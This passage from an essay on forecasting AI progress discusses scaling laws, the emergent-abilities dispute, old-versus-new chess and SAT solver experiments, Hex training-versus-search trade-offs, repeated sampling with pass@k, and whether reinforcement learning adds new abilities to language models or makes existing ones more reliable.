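Here *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the loss *L* is 1.73. Ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 10 percent, because 10^(−0.048) is 0.895. Halving the loss takes nearly two million times more compute.

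The loss is easier to interpret as a probability. At a loss of 1.73, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of *e*^(−1.73), or 18 percent. With a thousand times more compute the formula predicts a loss of 1.24 and a probability of 29 percent. GPT-2's figure was about 10 percent, though on different text. (Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have measured GPT-2's in bits and GPT-3's in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, the fall was about a quarter.)

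This curve is better evidence about compute than the ones for chess or protein structure, because its points come from models built the same way at different sizes. It also extrapolated well, with GPT-3's loss staying close to the line for several orders of magnitude beyond the range in which Kaplan and colleagues had fitted it.

Kaplan and colleagues published the curve with a mistaken recommendation to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that by 2023 this correction had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and they attribute the original error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had used.

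The slope also depends on the set-up. Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so later researchers subtract an estimated floor and fit a power law to the remainder. Gundlach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.093, and Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and split it into tokens differently, got 0.154. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 1,700 times as much compute with the first exponent and 90 times as much with the second.

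### Why the loss did not predict abilities

Loss is averaged over the whole text, so a single ability may barely affect it. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1 percent to 100 percent, its average loss falls by ln 100 / 10,000, or about 0.0005. That is 0.03 percent of GPT-3's loss. Gwern makes the same point about pronouns. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

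In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, by asking people to guess the next letter. By 1996, a counting program had reached 1.46 bits per character. In 2011, in a passage that Gwern quotes, Collobert and colleagues asked whether a program could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the remaining gap of about 0.2 bits. If it could, large differences in ability would correspond to small differences in loss.

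GPT-3's most surprising ability was that it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern knew the scaling curve well, but he was not aware of anyone who had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, or of anyone who knew what another thousandfold increase would bring.

In weather forecasting, users care about the error itself, so they can say fairly easily how much smaller it has to be. In 2020, nobody knew what loss a language model would need to reach before it could do something like write reliable software. Someone forecasting AI progress therefore knew the slope *m* but couldn't calculate a waiting time without the remaining distance Δ.

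### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. They listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys the debate that followed. It cites a case in which accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters to 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion.

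Schaeffer and colleagues replied that coarse scoring produces such jumps. A sum of two three-digit numbers can have four digits, and a test that gives no partial credit requires all of them to be right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*⁴. The scores then imply the following:

| Parameters | Whole sums right | Implied share of digits right |
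|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The last column has no sudden jump. It rises by about 19 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 11 per doubling after that. A real model's errors on different digits are not independent, because one missed carry can make the next digit wrong. The calculation still shows that smooth progress can look abrupt. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic tests, the GPT-3 family's scores improved smoothly.

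Berti and colleagues doubt that all-or-nothing scoring explains the jumps. If the right answer is 9,724 and a model writes 2,724, partial credit treats it as nearly right although it is off by 7,000. Wei and colleagues still found jumps on some tasks, including one on French–English translation, when they gave partial credit. In a wider survey of tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a jump only if it scored above 100 on their scale. That is a very high bar, since four models that got 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would score 8.5.

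Later experiments gave mixed results. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes and still saw jumps in scores that account for the model's confidence. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a threshold, and then rose, largely regardless of model size. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that when the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. However, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp jumps when they analysed more than 5,000 publicly available models on twelve tests, although averaging over so many different models could have blurred some.

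A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. They trained at least 200 small models at each of several sizes, varying only the random starting values within each size. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose smoothly. A single run can therefore show a real jump even though the odds of success change gradually. This is of limited help to forecasters because a company usually trains its largest model only once.

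By 2026, coarse scoring was a good explanation for some of the jumps but not all. Finer scores can reveal progress while the main score is still near zero. But people who need correct sums have little use for a model that gets half the digits right, so the jump in usefulness is real even if it was predictable.

### Why there was no slow GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used a design from early 2018, according to Gwern. For about two years the main ideas existed, but no version of GPT-3 did, not even a slow one. The main thing missing was a training run costing about five million dollars. In 2019, no program learned new tasks well from a few examples, so someone who took the lack of a prototype as a sign that more compute would not be enough could have wrongly concluded that an essential idea was missing.

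A single graphics card doing 10 trillion operations a second could have trained GPT-3 in about a thousand years. But this slow method was an unbounded solution, and nobody could have watched it do the task badly at first and then waited for it to speed up. Researchers could only have trained smaller models, which were worse at the task.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said of neural networks in general that "the ideas were all there", and that the field lacked data, compute and the conviction to combine them. This is nearly the opposite of McCarthy's view. McCarthy's view is easier to defend for dates before 2017, because researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the design that GPT-2 and GPT-3 use. Gwern thinks that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, but less efficiently. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that at 2023 budgets, a common recurrent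 design called the LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as a transformer. At that ratio, training GPT-3 would have cost nearly two billion dollars, which probably no one would have paid.

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 counts as a hit even under the strict rule, because OpenAI scaled up the same basic design and got better performance on the same kinds of tasks. Later progress is harder to credit to compute alone. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model does substantially better on a broad test of exam-style questions.

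### Advances that need a large computer

Small prototypes can also understate what a method will do with more compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, describes a study in which Josephson's team at the University of Chicago divided improvements in language models into those that help at any size and those that help mainly at large sizes. Three improvements of the first kind together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 in tests on a model about a tenth the size of GPT-2. The team estimated from earlier research that improvements of the second kind could cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

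Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem, and its benefits were not obvious. It became important as models grew. But nearly all the advances in the second group were the transformer or derivatives of it, so the evidence comes largely from one invention.

Gundlach and colleagues examined the transformer more directly by training small transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, 29 times as much to reach a lower one, and about 77 times as much at 2017 compute budgets. Epoch AI's earlier figures of 6.3 and 26 come from a previous version of this study. Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements they considered had together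 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Hoffmann's correction accounted for 88 percent of that reduction.

The extrapolation is long, extending about five orders of magnitude beyond the team's LSTM experiments, which used models with under 30 million parameters. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and better settings might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the total when the team varied the difference in slope by 25 percent. In an earlier, lower estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress in methods, but added that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

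Better training text is another explanation for the gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that runs this small don't show gains that appear only in large models, and that many design changes mattered because they made large training runs possible. The Pile, a large and varied text collection, did worse in their tests than an older and much smaller one, but they expect it to do better in large training runs.

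Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the automation of AI research, objects that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of the best chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. The transformer experiments partly support Davidson, because the LSTM was already falling further behind the transformer at sizes a university could afford.

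### A trillion times more compute

How much could people have achieved with the methods of 2020 if computing had been almost unlimited? Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks readers to imagine that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster. The largest projects of 2020 could then have used about 10³⁵ operations instead of 10²³. He sketches five:

- a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games and the text of the internet;
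- a successor to GPT-3 with 10¹⁷ parameters, in an organisation of copies that divide up tasks and check each other's work;
- a simulated world in which intelligent creatures evolve;
- engineering software that invents designs and tests them in detailed simulations;
- a rough copy of a scanned human brain, with the missing details filled in at random and then adjusted by trial and error.

Kokotajlo estimated a 90 percent chance that at least one would have produced AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution by the end of 2020. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines implied about 50 percent. He calculated that raising Cotra's figure to just 80 percent would move the model's middle estimate for when such AI would arrive from shortly after 2050 to around 2040.

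He later listed ways he could be wrong. The scaling curve might flatten, as he thought it might have for LSTMs, and he gave a 20 percent chance of this happening within the next millionfold increase in compute. The evolution project would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate for repeating natural evolution. He also conceded that he had mostly described how to train the systems and had left readers to judge whether those systems would transform the world.

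The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to the brain project by pointing to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The same procedure should produce a simulated worm for about $3 of computing, yet as far as he knew, nobody had made a convincing one. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because each of their few neurons can be specialised. Shah thought that even a factor of a hundred would only raise the cost to $300. He thought the main problem was that the plan left too much unspecified, including how the neurons connect and how outside signals enter the brain. Guessing these details would produce gibberish, and searching through every possibility would take more computing power than the builders had.

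Shah's objection is strong because it questions whether the brain project is an unbounded solution at all. Nobody could write down every step of that project, as Shannon could for his exhaustive chess search. The language-model project has better support because it starts from a working partial prototype with a measured curve, but it extends that curve far beyond the range anyone has tested. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes about twenty years, and by then researchers will no longer be using the methods of 2020.

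### Who read the curve correctly

OpenAI made the clearest early forecast when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It argued that because tasks such as translation are part of the general problem of predicting text, "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". This was correct, though OpenAI did not say when performance would increase or by how much.

After GPT-3 came out in May 2020, Gwern expected the gains to continue and recommended models 100 to 1,000 times larger. He admitted that he had recently been wrong to think the curve might already be bending at around 100 billion parameters. He also wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. By his account, most researchers ignored or dismissed the result, and DeepMind saw compute mainly as a tool for finding the right algorithms one at a time. Gwern was arguing against these sceptics, so his descriptions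 of them deserve some caution.

Other forecasters had looked at what AI could do and assumed that it would get better at the same things. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an Epoch AI newsletter, collects several examples. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks that a programmer can specify precisely. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for answering questions, programming or mathematics. A few years later, a popular view in economics was that AI was a source of cheap predictions, just before systems that generate text and images became dominant.

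Erdil warns against making the same mistake by imagining future AI as a better chatbot. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he prefers to reason from the human brain, which he estimates performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first thirty years of life. The largest training runs passed that total in about 2023, so on this view the main thing missing is a good enough algorithm.

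To estimate when the search will succeed, Erdil assumes that it could take up to 10⁴⁵ operations, his upper limit for the computation that evolution could have done. He estimates that people have used at most 10³⁰ so far and expects that total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If each of the fifteen orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to be enough, covering three of them gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he halves to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model. The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10³⁵ operations, the same calculation would give 60 percent before halving.

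## Controlled experiments: trading hardware, algorithms and thinking time

In all the historical cases, computers and programs improved together. Experimenters can separate their effects by running an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one. They can also keep the method the same and vary the amount of compute used to train a system and the amount it uses on each task.

### Two chess matches

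In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment on chess programs. His proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Separating them takes two matches:

1. Run the old program on a computer of its own time, and find out how little compute the new program needs to beat it.
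2. Run the new program on a computer of its own time, and find out how much compute the old program needs to beat it.

The two answers can differ greatly. Christiano imagined that the new program might win the first match with 1 percent of the old computer's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's power to compete in the second. This can happen because programmers write for the machines they have. A technique that helps only in deep searches is useless on a slow machine, so nobody adds it until computers get faster. An old program without it may waste much of a new computer's speed.

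The first match tests views like McCarthy's, that old hardware would have been good enough with better programs. The second tests the assumption behind the positive form of the inference, that an old program would have gained the ability with more compute alone.

In 2019, Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already run something close to the first match, and published the results in 2020 as *Measuring hardware overhang*. Hippke limited how many positions a strong modern program, Stockfish 8, could search, and measured its rating in 10,000 games against older programs and slower copies of itself, then worked out which computers could have searched that many positions. Stockfish 8 reached 2850 points, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second, and a 100-megahertz desktop computer from 1994 could do about 70 million.

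In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the chess programs then available for ordinary computers were rated only 2400 to 2500. So by 1994 people could already buy a home computer fast enough for champion-level chess, but they didn't have a program that could play at that level on it.

These figures also show how much a single program gains from more compute. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400 at 100,000 million instructions per second, so it gained 550 points from a 1,470-fold increase in compute, or about 174 points per tenfold increase. The regression by Thompson and colleagues gave 242 points per tenfold increase across chess programs from different dates. The lower figure for a single program is consistent with the suspicion that such a regression includes some gains from better methods in its estimate for hardware, although the two figures cover different ranges of playing strength.

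Hippke kept memory size constant, which may be unrealistic for very old machines. Christiano raised the more basic problem that some of the knowledge in modern chess programs comes from large computers, which play or analyse huge numbers of games during development. Somebody in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 but might not have had the computers to develop it.

For the second match, described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke ran Rebel 6, from a series that had won the computer championship in 1992, against Stockfish on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. A program that never scores could be 1,000 or 3,000 rating points weaker, so the match gave no useful estimate of the difference in strength. Hippke thought collecting just ten draws might take 15 days of computing.

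Hippke therefore chose two closer opponents, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, but good processors costing under $1,000 had become only about eight times as fast over those eight years. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating list, but only 30 percent of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish developers' own tests, where versions of the program play each other and differences come out larger. Hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress and better algorithms the rest.

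The experiment's own figures suggest a somewhat higher share for compute. A 32-fold increase is five doublings, and faster hardware accounted for three of them. If each doubling adds the same number of points, faster hardware closed 60 percent of the gap.

Stockfish 3 was thus a slow working prototype of a program as strong as Stockfish 13, which supports Erdil's view that slow, strong chess programs existed although nobody announced them. A forecaster in 2013 who knew that the program needed to be 32 times faster, and who correctly expected processor speed to double every 2.7 years, would have predicted a wait of about 13 years. The actual wait was eight years, because programmers improved the software as well.

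All the games lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected similar results in longer games, but this is uncertain because each doubling of compute helps less than the last. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke estimated that a doubling adds about 300 points on a very slow machine, about 70 in the range where programs usually run, and only about 30 after about ten doublings. Stockfish 3 might therefore need more than 32 times the compute to catch up in slow games.

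Some of the improvement that the matches credit to algorithms also depends on training compute. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network, and neither match counts the compute used to train it. The problem is much bigger in Go. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that KataGo, a program that uses neural networks, has a strong amateur rank even when it runs on one processor core and examines a single continuation per move, and that older programs can't reach this rank on large clusters of computers. The rules of the first match would count this as an enormous gain in software. But people with old computers could not have trained the network, so the experiment would show only that they could have run the program.

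### Old and new logic solvers

Another commenter objected that chess is a poor guide to AI, because its long history of small, steady improvements is unusual. In some fields a single paper cuts the compute needed by many orders of magnitude, and in others nearly all the progress comes from hardware.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes a similar experiment with SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a long logical formula and looks for a way to make each variable true or false so that the whole formula is true. Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, each on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. A solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

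| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. If a problem counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers solves it, both groups solved 124 problems.

The old solvers solved 27 more problems on the new computer than on the old one, and on the old computer the new solvers solved 41 more than the old solvers. If these gains simply added up, the new solvers would have solved 121 problems on the new computer. They solved 191 (the bottom right-hand figure), so about half of the total improvement came from combining new software with the new computer. This is the third part of Christiano's division, software adapted to bigger computers. For example, MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, solved the most problems of any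 solver on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one.

The averages also hide big differences between solvers of the same generation. On the 1999 computer, Grasp solved 73 problems and siege only 37. On the 2019 computer, Grasp solved 76 and siege 93, so someone who compared them on the old computer would have picked the wrong solver for the new one. An even older method, in a version written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. All three programs gave correct answers but were slow, yet twenty years of faster hardware more than doubled the number of problems siege solved and barely changed the results of the other two. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to measure how each program's results changed with compute.

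The comparison has biases in both directions. Each solver used one processor core and at most 512 megabytes of memory, so the old solvers could not use much of the 2019 machine's capacity. But the problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and Fichte and colleagues chose the set partly by testing it with a modern solver, which probably favoured the newer programs.

### Training and thinking in Hex

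Compute can be used to train a learning system or to give it more thinking time per move, and one can partly replace the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, where two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex suits this experiment because its rules are the same on a board of any size and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play.

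Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of a tree search. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other in about 700 million games.

Early in training, a network plays at random and extra compute makes no difference. Performance then rises by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until the network reaches perfect play. Each extra row on the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If the amount of compute people can afford doubled every year, perfect play would become possible on a board one row larger every 2.8 years.

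Results on small boards also accurately predicted results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes. This is encouraging for forecasts based on prototypes that handle only small cases. But Hex has very simple rules, and Jones warned that other games might not scale as smoothly.

To study thinking time, Jones varied how many positions a trained network could search before each move, from one to 512. A better-trained network needed less search to play equally well. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in inference compute, until the network was searching only one position.

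This exchange rate can turn a slow success into a forecast. Suppose a model does a task, but only with 225 times more inference compute than anyone will pay for. Since 225 is 15 × 15, closing the gap takes two tenfold increases in training compute, or a factor of 100. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as it recently has for notable language models, the wait is

ln 100 / ln 4 ≈ 3.3 years.

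If nobody trains a better model and the price of computing halves every year, the wait is log₂ 225, or nearly eight years. If better training also cuts the cost 5.1-fold a year, the combined reduction is about tenfold a year, and the wait falls to about two years and four months. This calculation combines figures from Hex and language models that don't really belong together, and applying it to another task would require measuring the exchange rate for that task first. Still, a slow success can become practical much sooner than cheaper hardware alone would make it, because developers also train better models.

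The exchange has a limit. When Jones gave a network more search, its play improved quickly at first and then levelled off, and poorly trained networks levelled off well short of perfect play. An exhaustive search like Shannon's would make even these networks play perfectly, but some tasks remain out of a given model's reach at any practical compute budget.

If a forecaster gives today's model more and more thinking time and it never succeeds, the result applies only to that model. The next model may start from a higher level of performance and succeed with very little thinking time, even if no earlier model could do the task slowly.

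### Many attempts at the same task

Jones also noticed that a Hex program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in a quantity proportional to its compute, and the highest number won. Repeated sampling, one of the simplest ways to use inference compute on a language model, actually relies on random draws like these. The user asks for many independent answers to the same question and hopes that one is right.

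Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has probability *p* of solving a particular task in one attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99 percent chance in 500. Averaging this probability over the tasks in a test gives the expected pass@k.

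*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per task. The models are weak by today's standards, but the pattern in their results is still informative.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, fixing real software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, programming contest problems | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
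| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models, programming contest problems | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time fixed 43 percent of the software bugs in one attempt, and a weaker model given 250 attempts fixed more. Repeated attempts can also be cheaper. Over the whole test, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24 percent for $39.

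The Pythia results show that the measure can be both useful and misleading. Some of the 57 percent on mathematics is probably luck, since many answers to such problems are small whole numbers and a weak model with 10,000 guesses will hit some of them. Nobody can guess a working program that way, and the Pythia models never solved the programming problems. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little computer code in training. If so, compute would have been better spent on training with better data than on more attempts.

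The curves for related models have nearly the same shape but start in different places when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. So if a small model needs a hundred times more attempts to go from 20 to 50 percent, a larger model from the same family probably needs about a hundred times more too. A forecaster who has a full curve for the small model and only a few attempts from the large one can sketch the rest of the large model's curve.

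The measure is meaningless without a limit on attempts, because any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will eventually produce every correct answer, just as the British Museum algorithm eventually produces every proof. A success in 250 attempts is a slow working prototype if someone can run that many and pick out the good one, whereas a task that would take 10³⁰ attempts is solvable only if attempts are unlimited.

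### Recognising the right answer

If only one of a model's 10,000 answers is correct, the user still has to find that one. A proof checker can do this automatically for formal proofs, and the user can run tests on programs. Brown and colleagues found that without such a check, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappears. When they raised the number of attempts at mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But the accuracy of the best method they tried for choosing one answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

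Three methods of choosing among a model's answers all stopped improving at about 100 attempts. The first takes the most common answer, which can't work when the correct answer is rare. The second uses another model, trained to score answers, and picks the answer with the highest score. The third combines the two.

When correct answers are rare, the checker must be extremely accurate. If one answer in 10,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also one in a thousand wrong ones, it will accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one. An answer picked at random from those it accepts will be correct only about 9 percent of the time.

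Software tests are less reliable than this. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3 percent of the bug-fixing tasks gave different results when run twice on the same solution. Among 122 contest problems with known correct solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. A programmer with a new bug may have no test for the fix. The 56 percent figure is therefore a good measure of what the model could produce, but it overstates what most users would have got from it.

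A slow success gives more useful warning when a cheap, reliable checker can pick out the correct answers. Anyone willing to pay for many attempts can then use the ability straight away, and everyone else can wait for the price to fall. Without such a checker, cheaper attempts don't help much, and the ability becomes practical only when the model succeeds more often or someone finds a better way to judge its answers.

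### Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

A developer with a good checker can also use it in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to correct ones. Since about 2024, this method has greatly improved models' results in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or mainly makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

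The answer matters for forecasting. If training mostly makes rare successes frequent, the problems a model solves at least once in a few hundred attempts are also the ones it could solve reliably after training. A success that took hundreds of attempts would then be an excellent early sign, and repeated failure would be good evidence that this kind of training won't help.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They found that trained models do better with one attempt, but the original models, called base models, catch up and overtake them when both get tens or hundreds of attempts. These are their results for one model with 7 billion parameters:

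| Mathematics problems | Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 1 | 9.9% | 42.5% |
| Used in training | 256 | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Not used in training | 1 | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| Not used in training | 256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |

In a separate test on 30 hard contest problems, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers and found that most were not lucky guesses. For example, the base model had solved 25 very difficult problems from a school mathematics set, and it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

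The table also shows how far training closed the gap between the base model's slow performance, its success rate with 256 attempts, and its fast performance, its success rate with one. Training closed 57 percent of that gap on the problems it used, but only 31 percent on new problems. So even if the base model's successes mark the limit, they don't show how soon training will reach it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the fall in pass@256 hides real gains. Training typically gives a model eight attempts at each problem. If only one succeeds, the estimated value of *p* is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it pushes the model towards a few solutions, and the model may then lose the ability to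 solve other problems.

To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve a noticeable share of them but stopped solving a larger number of other problems. A few of the new successes could be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256. In a better test, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

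The gains were small, however. A training method designed to concentrate on such problems left pass@256 unchanged on one test and raised it by less than half a point on two others. On a fourth, a contest with only 30 problems, it rose by ten points, or three problems. The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one set of training problems.

Most other recent results are closer to Yue and colleagues' view:

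- *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects school-level contest problems that popular base models are unlikely to solve in 1,024 attempts. The models with reinforcement learning that its creators tested did not solve substantially more.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The base model solved every one of them within 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught it to set out its answers in a better form, though longer training also brought a modest improvement in reasoning.
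- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports net changes in the share of solvable problems of between −0.6 and 1.8 percentage points on 671 hard physics problems, and between −0.2 and 2.1 on 276 contest mathematics problems.
- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion parameters through its training. Its success in one attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and in 256 attempts from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. The rise in the second figure contradicts the idea that training always narrows what a model can do, but the base model could already solve nearly everything.

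*Select and Improve* (2026) offers an explanation for these results. Models in its experiments first learned to solve multi-step problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by choosing one of the two at random. Reinforcement learning then helped the models that had learned both strategies choose the right one for each problem. Models that knew only one strategy improved on the problems that suited it but levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent overall, because they never discovered the other.

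Outside help can get around this limit. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions could solve problems its base model could not, at every number of attempts they tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability and gave the model a teacher's guidance on them. After reinforcement learning, the model did better with one attempt and with 256. In both cases the new ideas came from the teacher, so neither result shows that a model can find them unaided.

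The two sides of the dispute are closer on long tasks than they seem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. As with the digits of a sum, a model that gets each step right with probability *q* completes *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Attempts needed on average, if 90% of steps are right | If 99% are right |
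|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.7 |
| 100 | About 38,000 | 2.7 |
| 200 | About 1.4 billion | 7.5 |

Training that only makes single steps more reliable can therefore take a 200-step task from practically impossible to fairly easy. By Yue and colleagues' test, this would count as a new ability, although the model has learned no new kind of step. A forecaster could have predicted the change by measuring the reliability of single steps, but would have had no warning if they had waited for one slow success on the whole task.

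One success in a few hundred attempts is good evidence that training can make an ability more reliable, provided that developers have a way to check the results. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that training won't help, especially for long tasks. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Results improved with longer training, which suggests that the largest companies may get more new abilities from the same method.

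### Revealing an ability before it appears

When every existing model performs no better than chance, giving models more attempts or thinking time produces no trend for a forecaster to extrapolate. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of one task, can provide an earlier signal. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have it, and that using more examples makes it appear in still weaker ones.

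Their method has four steps:

1. Take a series of small models, all of which do the task no better than chance when they see only a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each model on different amounts of data, from a few hundred examples upwards.
3. For each amount of data, find the prediction loss at which models begin to do better than chance.
4. Fit a curve to these starting points, and follow it back to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt.

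If *D* is the number of examples, the curve has the form

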